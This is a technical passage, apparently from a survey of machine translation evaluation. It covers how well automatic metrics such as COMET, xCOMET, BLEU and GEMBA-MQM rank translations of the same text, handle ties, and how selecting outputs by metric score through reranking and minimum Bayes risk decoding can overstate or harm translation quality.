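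The share of human ratings that a metric can save is roughly the square of the correlation between human and metric differences on individual passages. A correlation of 0.5 would save a quarter of the ratings. Averaged over all metrics and system pairs, the correlations in the six datasets were only 0.17 to 0.25, which would save 3% to 6%.

Having people rate the same passages from both systems usually saved more ratings. Some passages are harder for every system, so using different passages for each would have raised the variance of the human estimate by an average of 16% to 181%, depending on the dataset. Using the same passages would therefore reduce the 10,000 ratings per system needed for a one-point difference to roughly 3,600 to 8,600. A metric with a correlation of 0.5 would reduce that by another quarter, which still leaves thousands of passages for people to judge.

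## Ranking several good translations of the same text

Developers also use metrics to compare individual translations, for instance when a program generates several versions of a sentence and keeps the one with the highest score. For this, a metric has to rank translations of the same source text well. Many published segment-level correlations measure performance on an easier task, because they pool translations of many different texts.

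### Credit for recognising difficult texts

In this invented example, three systems have each translated three texts.

| Source text | Human scores | Metric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Greeting | 96, 94, 92 | 92, 94, 96 |
| News sentence | 80, 78, 76 | 76, 78, 80 |
| Legal clause | 60, 58, 56 | 56, 58, 60 |

The metric ranks the three translations of each text in the reverse of the human order. Its Pearson correlation with human scores over all nine translations is still 0.98, because it gives translations of the greeting high scores and those of the legal clause low ones, as people do. The within-source correlation, which averages the separate correlations for the three texts and so is not affected by their difficulty, is −1.

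A program that gave all three translations of each text their average human score would have a pooled correlation of 0.99 without reading any of them.

*Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation* (Perrella, Proietti and colleagues, 2024) introduced sentinel metrics to check how WMT validates metrics. One uses only the source text, another only the reference, and another only the machine output. The source-only and reference-only sentinels give every translation of a text the same score, so a sound test of how well metrics rank those translations should put these two at the bottom.

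*Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025) ranked the sentinels alongside ordinary metrics under four measures of agreement. On the pooled correlation, the source-only sentinel scored 0.262 and came 13th, and the reference-only sentinel scored 0.246 and came 15th. On the measures that compare only translations of the same source, both sentinels came 25th.

The source-only sentinel can predict quality because some texts are harder to translate than others. Length alone is a useful clue, since a longer text has room for more errors and MQM adds up the penalties. Ordinary metrics can learn the same clues from their training data, and Perrella and colleagues warned that the best ones might rely on such spurious correlations.

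### When every translation is good

Agrawal, Farinhas and colleagues (2024), in *Can Automatic Metrics Assess High-Quality Translations?*, measured how much of a metric's correlation with human ratings remains when comparing only translations of the same source, and then only the good ones. They used MQM ratings from WMT's 2022 and 2023 metrics tasks. They counted a translation as high-quality if it had fewer than 5 penalty points, which rules out any major error.

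For the high-quality comparison, they kept only the source texts that every system had translated well. This left fewer texts, each with the same number of translations as before. To make the other figures comparable, they averaged them over ten random subsets of the same size. The smaller sample made little difference by itself. The pooled correlation of xCOMET-XXL, the largest version of xCOMET, was 0.708 on the full data and 0.716 on the subsets.

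These are the Spearman correlations for English to German in 2023:

| Metric | Pooled | Within source | Within source, all high-quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| xCOMET-XXL | 0.716 | 0.481 | 0.326 |
| GEMBA-MQM | 0.621 | 0.462 | 0.368 |
| COMET | 0.584 | 0.461 | 0.202 |
| BLEU | 0.190 | 0.303 | 0.146 |

xCOMET-XXL's correlation with human scores falls by about a third when it is measured only among translations of the same text, which removes the effect of some texts being harder than others. BLEU's correlation rises, probably because BLEU scores depend on how many ways a text can be worded. This affects all translations of a text alike, so it cancels out when they are compared with each other.

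Agrawal and colleagues suggested that learned metrics do worse when comparing translations of the same text because they learn to score one translation at a time. Training them to compare several translations of a text might help.

All the correlations fell again among high-quality translations. Some of this drop was inevitable because the penalties in this group lie within 5 points of each other. xCOMET-XXL's Pearson correlation with human judgments fell from 0.484 to 0.385. The range formula would predict that drop if the spread within a source shrank by a quarter. It probably shrank by more, since a single major error normally creates a 5-point gap. If so, xCOMET-XXL's errors were smaller among the good translations than among the mixed ones.

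COMET correlated with human ratings as well as GEMBA-MQM did when the translations varied in quality, but little more than half as well when they were all good. Both metrics scored the same translations and were compared with the same ratings, so neither the narrow range of quality nor noise in the ratings can easily explain the difference. COMET was trained on Direct Assessment ratings of older systems, while GEMBA-MQM prompts GPT-4 to list errors.

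This contrast is much weaker in other languages. For Chinese to English, COMET fell from 0.315 to 0.183, and GEMBA-MQM fell by a similar proportion, from 0.423 to 0.264. xCOMET-XXL fell from 0.373 to 0.219 for Chinese to English and from 0.381 to 0.140 for Hebrew to English.

The decline was much smaller in the 2022 English-to-German data, where the version of COMET in that year's task fell from 0.358 to 0.314. Annotators found no errors in 51.5% of those translations, compared with 25.4% in 2023, so the full set was already closer to the high-quality set.

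The figures for single metrics are also uncertain, because the within-source correlations in the table varied by about 0.04 to 0.06 from one random subset to another. If the high-quality figures are about as uncertain, xCOMET-XXL's drop is roughly two and a half times its standard error, but GEMBA-MQM's is only one and a half times. The evidence for a general decline is stronger, because nearly every metric declined in all six datasets.

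### Equally good translations

When systems are strong, annotators judge many translations of the same sentence to be equally good. Deutsch, Foster and Freitag found in *Ties Matter* (2023) that 53% of the pairs of translations of the same source in the 2022 English-to-German data had equal MQM scores. In most of these pairs, the annotators marked no errors in either translation.

They used a small example to show why such ties cause trouble. Six translations have these penalties, where lower is better:

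| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Metric 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Metric 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Metric 1 is right about 14 of the 15 pairs and wrong about E and F. Metric 2 is right about the nine pairs with a real difference, but it also ranks A, B, C and D, which are equally good. The versions of Kendall's $\tau$ that WMT used from 2010 to 2020 ignored pairs that people had scored equally, so they would give Metric 2 a perfect 1 and Metric 1 0.78.

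Deutsch and colleagues proposed giving credit for correct ties:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{C + T}{N}$$

Here $C$ is the number of pairs that the metric puts in the right order, $T$ is the number that both the metric and the annotators score as equal, and $N$ is the total number of pairs. Metric 1 gets 93% and Metric 2 gets 60%.

One problem with this measure is that metrics with decimal scores almost never give two translations the same score. In the English-to-German data, the 2022 version of COMET gave tied scores to 1.3% of pairs, while a GPT-4 version of GEMBA did so for about 70%. Deutsch and colleagues therefore added a step called tie calibration, which treats two metric scores as equal if they differ by no more than a threshold.

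Suppose a third metric predicts penalties of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 1.2 and 2.1 for the six translations. Without a threshold for ties, its accuracy is 60%, the same as Metric 2's. With a threshold of 0.1, which treats scores within 0.1 of each other as equal, it gets three of the six ties right and its accuracy rises to 80%. With a threshold of 0.3, it gets all 15 pairs right, but with 0.8 it wrongly ties D with E. Tie calibration picks the threshold that gives the highest accuracy. This makes comparisons between metrics fairer, but it requires human scores, which a developer choosing between new translations doesn't have.

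Ties can also distort a within-source correlation. If a metric gives every translation of a text the same score, the correlation for that text is undefined, and researchers usually leave the text out of the average. When Deutsch and colleagues rounded the scores of an early version of MetricX into a few broad bands, its average correlation rose substantially because the texts whose translations were hardest for it to rank dropped out. The same effect may have raised GEMBA-MQM's correlation in the comparison by Agrawal and colleagues, since its penalties are whole numbers and many of its scores are equal. Its advantage over COMET among good translations could therefore be smaller than it appears in the table.

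Tie calibration leaves some doubts about validation. In *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*, the output-only sentinel came sixth on pairwise accuracy with ties, although it never saw the source text. Some of this success is legitimate, because a sentence that reads badly is usually a poor translation, but the sentinel can't detect when a fluent sentence has the wrong meaning. Perrella and colleagues also concluded that WMT's methods favoured metrics trained to imitate human ratings and metrics with continuous scores.

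### Evidence that metrics do better on good translations

Fomicheva and Specia (2019), in *Taking MT Evaluation Metrics to Extremes*, reached what looks like the opposite result. They tested a wide range of metrics on single sentences, most of them based on word overlap, and found them more reliable on average for good translations than for poor ones. Researchers had generally assumed that metrics were least reliable for good translations, since these can differ in wording from the reference. *Sentiment-Aware Measure (SAM) for Evaluating Sentiment Transfer by Machine Translation Systems* (2021) cites later work by Takahashi and colleagues that also found weaker correlations where human scores were low.

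Fomicheva and Specia suggested two reasons why metrics were less reliable on poor translations. A poor translation may share almost no words with the reference, which leaves an overlap metric with very little information. It also tends to contain many errors of different kinds, and their combined effect is hard to judge. Human raters were also less consistent on poor translations, so noisy ratings may explain part of the metrics' lower reliability.

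Their method largely avoids the restriction-of-range problem. It uses a measure from finance that fits a bell-shaped distribution to the data around each combination of human and metric scores and takes the correlation of that distribution. If a single bell-shaped distribution described all the data, this local correlation would be the same at every level of quality, whereas an ordinary correlation would fall within any narrow band, as it did for Agrawal and colleagues.

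The two studies also made different comparisons. Fomicheva and Specia analysed the relationship across sentences, so a metric could do well by scoring good translations of easier texts above good translations of harder ones. Agrawal and colleagues removed this advantage by comparing translations of the same text. They also defined high quality more strictly, while the earlier study included output from statistical systems, which were weaker than today's.

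Both results could therefore be correct. A metric's errors may be smaller on good translations, as the figures for xCOMET-XXL also suggest, while the differences between those translations are smaller still. The metric would then score each translation fairly accurately but often rank the wrong one first. This wouldn't explain COMET's steeper decline on the 2023 English-to-German data.

### Newer metrics and systems

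WMT's 2026 metrics task used pairwise difference correlation, which *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* proposed. For each pair of translations of the same source, this measure takes the difference between the two human scores and the difference between the two metric scores, then correlates these differences over all the pairs. Subtracting the scores cancels out the difficulty of the text, and near-ties have little effect on the correlation.

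*Hy-MT3*, a report on Tencent's translation models, lists some of the official results for the eight priority language pairs. Gemini 3.6 Flash, a language model used without reference translations, scored 0.736. The 2022 version of COMET scored 0.610, chrF 0.601, xCOMET-XXL 0.540 and CometKiwi 0.426.

COMET and chrF scored well above their within-source correlations for English to German in 2023, but the new measure is less informative about close comparisons. A correlation depends on squared differences, so a pair of translations 30 points apart counts about as much as a hundred pairs 3 points apart. The priority language pairs also included English to Northern Sámi and other languages with little training data, where differences between systems are probably large.

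*In the Blind* reports less favourable results using WMT's 2025 ratings. Given two translations of the same passage, MetricX agreed with human preferences 58.3% of the time, CometKiwi 56.6% and xCOMET 55.9%. These figures cover 25,824 translations of all quality levels in seven language pairs.

Noise in the human ratings limits how often any metric can agree with them. The earlier English-to-Japanese data implied an error of about 15 points in a single rating. If errors of that size are independent, a perfect metric would agree with the human ordering of two translations 10 points apart only about 68% of the time. A result of 58% is poor, but noise in the ratings explains part of the shortfall from 100%.

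*In the Blind* also looked at the translation that people had scored highest for each of 1,409 passages. On these translations, the correlation with human scores was 0.495 for MetricX, 0.166 for xCOMET and 0.071 for CometKiwi. Each passage contributed only one translation, so the low values for xCOMET and CometKiwi are not strong evidence that metrics fail to rank good translations of the same text.

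Differences between the seven language pairs may also explain much of the gap between the metrics. The best translations averaged 98.9 points for English to Simplified Chinese but 83.4 for English to Icelandic, and these scores are not comparable across language pairs. In the published averages for the seven pairs, human scores correlate at 0.82 with MetricX (reversed, since lower MetricX scores are better), −0.35 with CometKiwi and −0.44 with xCOMET. If the researchers pooled the languages, this pattern would have helped MetricX and hurt the other two.

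People can find these choices difficult too. Tencent had ten annotators score three translations of each of 217 Chinese and English texts. English translation experts then revised the scores, and Tencent treated the averages of the revised scores as correct. For pairs of translations of the same text, the annotators matched the correct answer about which was better 54.7% of the time on average, and the best annotator did so 61.3% of the time. Tencent's metric, TransRubric, which averages scores from two language models prompted to list errors and give a score, reached 59.9%. Annotators who gave both translations the same score could not match a preference for one of them, so ties may explain some of the low figures.

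### Comparing two translations directly

The metrics so far score each translation separately, and the higher score wins. *FiRE* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead gives a language model two translations at once. The model compares them on faithfulness to the source, fluency, and preservation of style. The translation that wins more of these comparisons wins overall. If they tie, faithfulness decides, followed by fluency and then style.

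To test this, three annotators compared pairs of translations into Chinese, about 1,600 each from English and Russian. They judged each pair directly, so researchers didn't have to infer a preference from two separate scores. The table shows agreement with the majority's overall choice, excluding pairs the majority called equal.

| Method | English to Chinese | Russian to Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| xCOMET-XXL | 55.7% | 58.0% |
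| CometKiwi-XXL | 61.4% | 61.2% |
| MetricX-24 | 61.6% | 67.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1, one overall comparison | 64.3% | 66.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1, three criteria | 65.3% | 70.1% |
| GEMBA-MQM | 41.5% | 37.6% |

Direct comparison beat MetricX by only 3 to 4 points when the model used all three criteria. The advantage was less consistent on older MQM data with another language model, QwQ. With QwQ, the method beat the best scoring metric by 4.2 points for Japanese to Chinese and 0.6 for Hebrew to English, but trailed it by 1.6 for English to German.

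GEMBA-MQM did worse than a coin toss because it often finds the same number of errors in both translations, or none in either. The resulting ties always count as wrong in a test without tied pairs. This version also used GPT-3.5, a weaker model than the GPT-4 that Agrawal and colleagues used.

Gao, Yang and colleagues also separated the pairs on which all three annotators agreed from those that split them two to one. On faithfulness for English to Chinese, seven language models agreed with the majority an average of 57.6% of the time on the unanimous pairs and 43.4% on the split pairs. The models had more trouble with close pairs, but the human answer was also less certain for those pairs.

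Swapping the order of the two translations also changed about a third of the models' judgments on each criterion for English to Chinese. Combining the three criteria made the overall choice more stable. DeepSeek-R1 gave the same overall answer in both orders 76.5% of the time, and its agreement with people barely changed.

### Detecting translations with no errors

A publisher may only need to know whether a translation is ready to use, not which of two good translations is slightly better. Agrawal and colleagues therefore tested whether metrics could identify translations in which MQM annotators had marked no errors. They rescaled each metric's scores to a maximum of 1 and treated a score of at least 0.99 as a prediction of no errors.

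Nine of the 15 metrics failed to give error-free translations scores near 1. BLEU and chrF gave them the lowest scores, and COMET also failed. The test is harsh for COMET, which wasn't trained to score every error-free translation near 1. A lower cutoff might have separated good translations from flawed ones.

Among the other metrics, xCOMET-XL and MetricX missed many error-free translations, but their top scores were more often correct. GEMBA-MQM and MaTESe, a trained metric that marks errors, found more of the error-free translations but also gave top scores to more flawed ones. GEMBA-MQM had the best balance for all language pairs, measured by the F1 score, which combines the share of a metric's top scores that are correct with the share of error-free translations it finds.

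However, GEMBA-MQM often found no errors in GPT-4 translations where people had marked some. GEMBA-MQM runs on GPT-4, and a model that mistranslates a phrase may well fail to detect that mistake when checking the translation. This bias would be most harmful when GPT-4 is one of the systems being compared.

Metrics can also report far too many errors. *In the Blind* found that xCOMET marked an average of 6.77 errors per paragraph in the 2025 data, compared with 0.72 for a human annotator. In the comparison with highly skilled translators described earlier, annotators missed four-fifths of the errors. If the annotators of the 2025 data missed the same share, xCOMET would still mark about twice as many errors as such translators would. A rule that accepted only paragraphs in which xCOMET marked no errors would reject many good translations.

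For 2026, WMT added a separate task for detecting error-free segments, which someone could publish without correction. WMT counted a segment as error-free if its human score was at least 85 out of 100 and the annotator had marked no errors. Errors could include style problems or failures to follow the instructions that came with the text. Metrics could not use reference translations, since publishers would rarely have them.

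WMT measured success with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which gives no credit for always choosing the more common answer:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

$TP$ is the number of error-free segments that the program accepts, and $FN$ is the number it rejects. $TN$ is the number of flawed segments that it rejects, and $FP$ is the number it accepts. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 segments are error-free, and that a program accepts 300 segments, of which 180 are error-free. Its accuracy is 76%, barely better than the 70% it would get by rejecting everything. Its MCC is 0.43, while rejecting everything counts as 0.

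Programs that produce a score still need a cutoff for accepting a segment, and the best cutoff may change from year to year. Garland and Berger compared two versions of their metric that separated good and bad translations about equally well overall. The first had a slightly higher MCC at its best cutoff, but the second stayed close to its best MCC over a wider range of cutoffs. They entered the second version as a precaution against the new contrastive ratings.

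The human labels depend on a cutoff too. With contrastive ratings, a translation near 85 could count as error-free or not depending on which other translations were on the same screen. Annotators can also disagree about whether a segment contains any error. When Garland and Berger had two sets of annotations for their development data, they accepted a segment if its average score was at least 85 and at least one set had no marked errors.

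## Choosing outputs by metric score

A translation model can translate the same sentence in many ways. Developers often have it generate from a handful to a thousand candidates and use a metric to choose the one that readers will see. The metric then has to compare translations of the same text, which metrics do fairly badly, especially when all the translations are good.

### The expected gain

Suppose that the human scores of one sentence's candidates have a standard deviation of $s$, and that the metric's correlation with those scores within the pool is $r$. If both sets of scores are normally distributed, a candidate whose metric score is $z$ standard deviations above the pool's average has an expected human score $rzs$ above average. The highest metric score among $n$ candidates is on average $m_n$ standard deviations above the mean, where $m_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ draws from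 a standard normal distribution. Compared with picking a candidate at random, choosing the one with the highest metric score therefore improves the expected human score by

$$\text{gain} = r \, s \, m_n$$

The value of $m_n$ is 0.56 for two candidates, 1.77 for 16 and 3.24 for 1,000. Going from 16 candidates to 1,000 takes over 60 times as much computation but less than doubles the gain.

The next table applies the formula to xCOMET-XXL's correlations for English to German, which come from the data of Agrawal and colleagues.

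| Translations compared | $r$ | Expected gain from the best of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Translations of many different texts | 0.72 | $1.26s$ |
| Translations of the same text | 0.48 | $0.85s$ |
| Translations of the same text, all high-quality | 0.33 | $0.58s$ |

A developer who relied on the pooled correlation of 0.72 would expect too much from choosing outputs by metric score. The other two rows are only rough guides, because they are based on outputs from different systems, while the candidates a developer chooses among usually come from a single model.

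The spread $s$ is also smaller in a strong pool. If human scores have a standard deviation of 10 points in a mixed pool and 4 points in a strong one, the expected gain falls from 8.5 points to 2.3. Narrowing the range reduces the gain by lowering both $s$ and $r$. Under the restriction-of-range formula, halving the spread lowers a correlation of 0.48 to 0.26 and leaves 27% of the original gain.

The gain in metric score overstates the real gain. In the earlier model, where a metric score is $a + bh + e$, the standard deviation of the metric's scores is $bs/r$, so the winner's score is $bsm_n/r$ above average. A developer who knows that $b$ metric points normally correspond to one human point would estimate the gain at $sm_n/r$. The real gain is $r^2$ times that estimate, or 23% of it when $r$ is 0.48 and 11% when $r$ is 0.33. The estimate is too high because the candidate with the highest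 score tends to be one that the metric has overrated. A metric's scale could already correct for this, but the correction would be right only for pools like the one used to set it.

### When selection overstates quality and when it does harm

Goodhart's law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when people use them for control. A better-known version, by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, is that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms. Two, regressional and extremal Goodhart, can arise from selection alone. The other two involve someone intervening in the system or pursuing different goals.

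In regressional Goodhart, which affects every imperfect metric, selecting for a high score also selects for the difference between the score and the true goal. Manheim and Garrabrant model the metric as the goal plus normally distributed noise, which is the model above with $b$ equal to 1. As long as $r$ is positive, a larger pool always gives a better expected choice because $m_n$ keeps rising as the pool grows, but the metric exaggerates the improvement.

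In extremal Goodhart, the selected outputs score so high that the usual relationship between the metric and the goal no longer holds. One cause, which Manheim and Garrabrant call model insufficiency, is that the metric has learned a relationship that is roughly right for ordinary outputs, and selection favours outputs where the approximation fails. The other is a change in regime, where the relationship itself differs above some score. Their example is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. Extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate because behaviour can change sharply as selection gets stronger.

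Whether selection does harm depends on how often the metric makes very large errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, studied the correlation between a measure and the goal among only the highest-scoring options. When both the goal and the errors are normally distributed, this correlation falls toward zero extremely slowly. When the goal has an upper limit and the errors follow an exponential distribution, which has a thicker tail, the expected result stops improving at some point, and further selection is useless but harmless. When the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the correlation becomes negative and further selection makes things worse. For such cases they suggest a rough limit on how small a fraction to select:

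$$\alpha = \sqrt{\frac{1}{r^2} - 1}$$

By this rule, keeping one candidate out of 16 would require a correlation of 0.998.

Many metrics have a maximum score, so their errors can't follow a power law, but a few terrible candidates with very high scores would have a similar effect. Suppose that $s$ is 10 points and $r$ is 0.48, except that one candidate in 1,000 is a fluent sentence unrelated to the source. People score it 60 points below the average candidate, while the metric scores it above all the others.

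| Candidates | Expected gain without the unrelated sentences | Expected gain with them |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.9 | 4.7 |
| 16 | 8.5 | 7.4 |
| 100 | 12.0 | 5.2 |
| 1,000 | 15.6 | −32 |

A pool of 16 rarely contains such a sentence, but a pool of 1,000 contains at least one 63% of the time. If the metric scores these sentences four standard deviations above average, its correlation across all candidates falls only from 0.48 to about 0.44. A researcher who validated the metric on a random sample of candidates would probably not suspect a problem.

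### Reranking and minimum Bayes risk decoding

Translation models traditionally choose their output by beam search, which builds a translation word by word while keeping a few of the most probable partial versions. The model assigns the resulting translation a high probability, but the translation is not necessarily good. *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability* (Freitag, Grangier and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a German sentence describing an outbreak that came "mit Ansage". Beam search produced the literal "with announcement". The human translators wrote "predictably" and "on cue", to which the model assigned a far lower probability.

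In reranking, the model generates $n$ candidates by sampling (drawing each word in turn at random, according to the model's probabilities). A reference-free metric scores each candidate against the source, and the program keeps the highest-scoring one.

Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding uses a metric that needs a reference. No human translation is available, so the program treats the candidates as stand-ins for one. It scores each candidate against every member of the pool and keeps the candidate with the highest average:

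$$\hat{h} = \arg\max_{h \in H} \frac{1}{|H|} \sum_{y \in H} u(h, y)$$

Here $H$ is the pool and $u(h, y)$ is the metric's score for candidate $h$ with $y$ as the reference. The candidates in this example are translations of the German sentence about the fire, and the scores are invented. The averages leave out each candidate's comparison with itself.

| Candidate | Against A | Against B | Against C | Against D | Average |
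|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: They were able to control the fire. | – | 75 | 90 | 30 | 65 |
| B: The fire could be stopped. | 75 | – | 80 | 45 | 67 |
| C: The fire was brought under control. | 90 | 80 | – | 35 | 68 |
| D: The fire could not be stopped. | 30 | 45 | 35 | – | 37 |

The program chooses C. The mistranslation, D, scores badly because it disagrees with the other three. Reranking lacks this protection, so D could win if the metric overlooked the word "not".

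The disadvantage of MBR decoding is how much computation it takes. A pool of 1,000 candidates requires a million metric scores per sentence, compared with 1,000 for reranking. Freitag and colleagues found that comparing all 1,000 candidates with only five of them required 5,000 scores and still gave large improvements over beam search, at least according to the metric.

### Professional translators judge the selected output

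To test whether people agreed with the metrics' choices, Freitag and colleagues generated 1,000 candidate translations for each sentence in WMT's 2021 news test sets, between English and German in both directions. They ran MBR decoding with several metrics, including the learned metric BLEURT, and hired nine professional translators to mark errors under MQM. These are the results for English to German, with the newer of two BLEURT versions.

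| Translation | BLEU | BLEURT | Penalty points per segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 34.3 | 71.6 | 2.03 |
| MBR with BLEU | 34.7 | 70.5 | 1.86 |
| MBR with chrF | 34.2 | 71.4 | 2.14 |
| MBR with YiSi | 34.2 | 71.6 | 2.45 |
| MBR with BLEURT | 25.4 | 79.0 | 1.66 |
| Human translation | 31.5 | 75.6 | 0.39 |

The translators significantly preferred BLEURT's choices to the beam search output. Major errors from terms that didn't fit the context fell from 151 to 98, and major omissions from 18 to 7. BLEU fell by almost nine points, so a developer who relied on it would have rejected an improvement.

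However, BLEURT greatly exaggerated the improvement. It scored the selected output above the human translation, while the translators gave that output more than four times as many penalty points as the human translation. Selection closed 185% of the gap between beam search and the human translation when measured by BLEURT, but only 22% when measured by the translators' ratings. Regressional Goodhart predicts this kind of exaggeration, though BLEURT may also have been biased against the human translation.

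Translation from German to English had less room for improvement, since the beam search output had only 0.35 penalty points per segment. MBR with BLEURT lowered this to 0.27, which was not a significant difference, although the BLEURT score rose by three points.

Choosing translations by YiSi score seems to have made them worse for English to German, where they had 0.42 more penalty points than beam search translations. But for German to English they were slightly better, so the effect may depend on the language or on the particular translations.

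Further tests on English-to-German translation showed clearer harm. Freitag and colleagues tried MBR decoding with a smaller translation model and reranked the original candidates with two versions of COMET-QE. Three professional translators rated the results from 0 to 6. Each entry gives the score for beam search, then the score for the selected output.

| Method | Score from the selecting metric | Human rating |
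|---|---|---|
| MBR with BLEURT, larger model | 71.6 → 79.0 | 4.47 → 4.67 |
| MBR with BLEURT, smaller model | 69.7 → 70.5 | 4.31 → 3.55 |
| Reranking with COMET-QE (2020), larger model | 36.0 → 60.6 | 4.47 → 4.05 |
| Reranking with COMET-QE (2021), larger model | 10.9 → 12.8 | 4.47 → 3.44 |

In the last three rows, the metric's score rose while the human rating fell, so readers would have been better off with beam search. But this doesn't prove that choosing from more candidates made the translations worse. The gain formula measures improvement over a random candidate, and random candidates are often worse than beam search output. The selected translations could therefore be better than the average candidate and still be worse than beam search output, even without extremal Goodhart. To settle this, researchers would need human ratings of the translations chosen from pools of different sizes,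 such as 10, 100 and 1,000 candidates.

The translations themselves are better evidence of extremal Goodhart. Some translations chosen by reranking contained crucial errors or had nothing to do with the source sentence, yet COMET-QE had scored them above every other candidate in the pool. Freitag and colleagues suggested that MBR decoding avoided this because it penalises candidates that differ from the rest.

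That protection depends on the quality of the candidate pool. The smaller model may have produced too few good candidates for one to win or for them to serve as useful references. BLEURT scores suggest that the lack of good candidates to choose from mattered more than the lack of good references. Choosing among the larger model's candidates, with the smaller model's as references, scored 76.2, while the reverse scored 73.0.

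### Wrong numbers and names

In *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2022), Amrhein and Sennrich used selection to look for errors that a metric misses. They generated 100 candidates for each of about 2,000 sentences, again between English and German, and compared the choices of COMET, BLEU and chrF++, a version of chrF that also matches words. In one source sentence, a musician named Green left his band in 1970. chrF++ picked a translation with the right year, but COMET picked one with 1980.

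A program flagged numbers that didn't match between the source and the translation, and the researchers then checked these by hand to exclude harmless differences such as "3 pm" and "15:00".

| Metric used to select | Numbers that were wrong |
|---|---|
| BLEU | 4.4% |
| chrF++ | 4.6% |
| COMET, trained on DA ratings (2020) | 7.2% |
| COMET, trained on MQM ratings (2021) | 16.6% |

The outputs for all four metrics came from the same pools of candidates, so the candidates can't explain the difference. The pattern was similar for people's names in English to German translation, where both versions of COMET did clearly worse than BLEU and chrF++. For German to English, the 2020 version did about as well as BLEU.

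Amrhein and Sennrich also measured how far small changes to a correct translation lowered its average COMET score. Changing one digit in a number lowered the score by 0.024 for German to English and 0.011 for English to German, while changing one letter in an ordinary noun lowered it by 0.270 and 0.180. The scores of two correct human translations of the same sentence typically differed by 0.111, so slightly better wording could outweigh a wrong date. Even with human references, COMET was less sensitive to numbers and names than to nouns, so the problem didn't come only from the poor translations that stand in for references in MBR decoding.

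This fits the definition of model insufficiency. Of the methods tested, beam search made the fewest errors in numbers, so the training data for a metric built on ordinary system output would have contained few such errors. A random sample of candidates contains more of them, and selection by metric score can pick a candidate with a wrong number whenever the rest of the sentence scores well.

The researchers then retrained COMET on about 61,000 extra examples with altered numbers or names and lower scores. With the largest penalty, number errors became less common, but for English to German the retrained COMET still did worse than BLEU and chrF++. Retraining changed COMET's average system-level correlation with human ratings by at most 0.006. Researchers who validated the metric in the standard way, by checking this correlation, would therefore have learned almost nothing about its weakness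 with numbers and names or about the partial improvement.

In the study, selecting translations with COMET produced more errors of a particular kind. This doesn't show that the translations were worse overall, because nobody outside the research team rated them and they could have been better in other ways.

### Smaller gains for stronger models

If a strong model's candidates are closer in quality, people should see less benefit from selecting among them. Tan, Mitani and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation*, using five sizes of the language model Qwen2.5. They used CometKiwi to rerank up to 1,024 candidates per text, and four bilingual annotators scored English-to-Japanese translations of 50 segments under the ESA method. The baseline was a single random candidate, as in the gain formula.

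| Model size (parameters) | One candidate | Best of 1,024 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 45.7 | 62.2 | 16.5 |
| 7 billion | 44.7 | 67.4 | 22.8 |
| 14 billion | 60.2 | 69.8 | 9.6 |
| 32 billion | 67.1 | 73.0 | 5.9 |
| 72 billion | 69.4 | 74.6 | 5.2 |

Selection helped every model, but the largest gained less than a quarter as much as the 7-billion-parameter model. With $m_n$ at about 3.25 for 1,024 candidates, the product $rs$ falls from 7.0 points to 1.6 between these two models. The ratings don't separate the effect of a smaller spread from that of a lower correlation. Fifty segments is a small sample, so the 3-billion-parameter model's slight lead over the next size up, with one candidate each, is probably due to chance.

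Larger pools also seem to help less than the formula predicts. Under the formula, the best of eight candidates should give 44% of the gain from the best of 1,024. For the 7-billion-parameter model translating English to Chinese, eight candidates gave 83% of the gain as measured by a metric called Remedy, 73% by MetricX and 61% by xCOMET. One explanation is that CometKiwi is worse at ranking the candidates it scores highest. Another is that a translation can't be better than flawless, while the formula assumes no upper limit on quality.

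The results for English to Icelandic suggest that choosing by metric score made the translations worse. As the pool grew, scores on all the neural metrics rose steadily, while BLEU and chrF++ scores fell for every model except the largest. A fall in BLEU is weak evidence by itself, since BLEU also fell when translators preferred BLEURT's choices. But Tan and colleagues looked at the output and found that the models often switched into unrelated languages such as Chinese, and that the neural metrics didn't penalise this. Human raters didn't score the Icelandic translations, so how much worse they became is unknown.

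### Evaluating selected output with a different metric

Developers who select outputs with one metric often report results with another, hoping to avoid an inflated score. This works only if the two metrics make different mistakes. In *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) compared metric scores with human ratings and found that neural metrics overestimated the quality of selected output even when a different neural metric had selected it.

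The gain formula can be extended to show why. Suppose that both metrics have a correlation of $r$ with human scores within the pool, and that their errors have a correlation of $c$ with each other. When one metric selects and the other evaluates, the ratio of the reported gain to the real gain is

$$1 + c\,\frac{1 - r^2}{r^2}$$

When $r$ is 0.48, a second metric whose errors are independent of the selecting metric's would show the right gain on average. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, the second metric would show 2.7 times the real gain. The selecting metric itself, with a $c$ of 1, would show 4.3 times the real gain. Neural metrics probably share many errors, since most have similar designs and are trained on similar data. This may be why xCOMET scores kept rising more than other metrics' scores when CometKiwi was used to choose from larger pools, because Unbabel developed both.

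Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues call the problem metric interference in *Adding Chocolate to MINT* (2025). They generated 20 candidates per segment with Tower-v2, a translation language model, and compared MBR decoding with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next word. The table shows the change in each metric for English to Chinese.

| Metric used to select | COMET | BLEURT | CometKiwi | xCOMET | chrF |
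|---|---|---|---|---|---|
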